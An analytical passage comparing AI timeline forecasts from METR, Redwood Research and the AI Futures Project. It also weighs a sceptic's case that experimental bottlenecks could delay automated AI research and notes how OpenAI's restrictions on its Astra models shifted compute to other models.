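Slower forecasts mostly predate METR's assessment. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* criticised the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one uncertain assumption about how quickly AI becomes able to do longer tasks. Changing that assumption could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The criticism still applies to the full model, but less to the AI Futures group's simpler methods. The 2032 forecast also doesn't include the speedup METR later found.

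Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the full AI Futures Model's date of February 2027, one of the first of these forecasts that can be checked.

A sceptic can accept that AI progress will continue. AI could make research two or three times as fast and still not find the missing idea until the 2030s if experiments remain the bottleneck, r is below 1 and the idea takes years to test. Nothing published by early December 2026 rules this out. METR's evidence makes it less likely than it seemed a year earlier, but most of that evidence is secret, and the public part measures progress on well-defined tasks.

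The AI Futures Project's November forecasts also assume that companies won't hold AI back, although Altman now wants them to. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that partial limits may not slow research much. When it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models.
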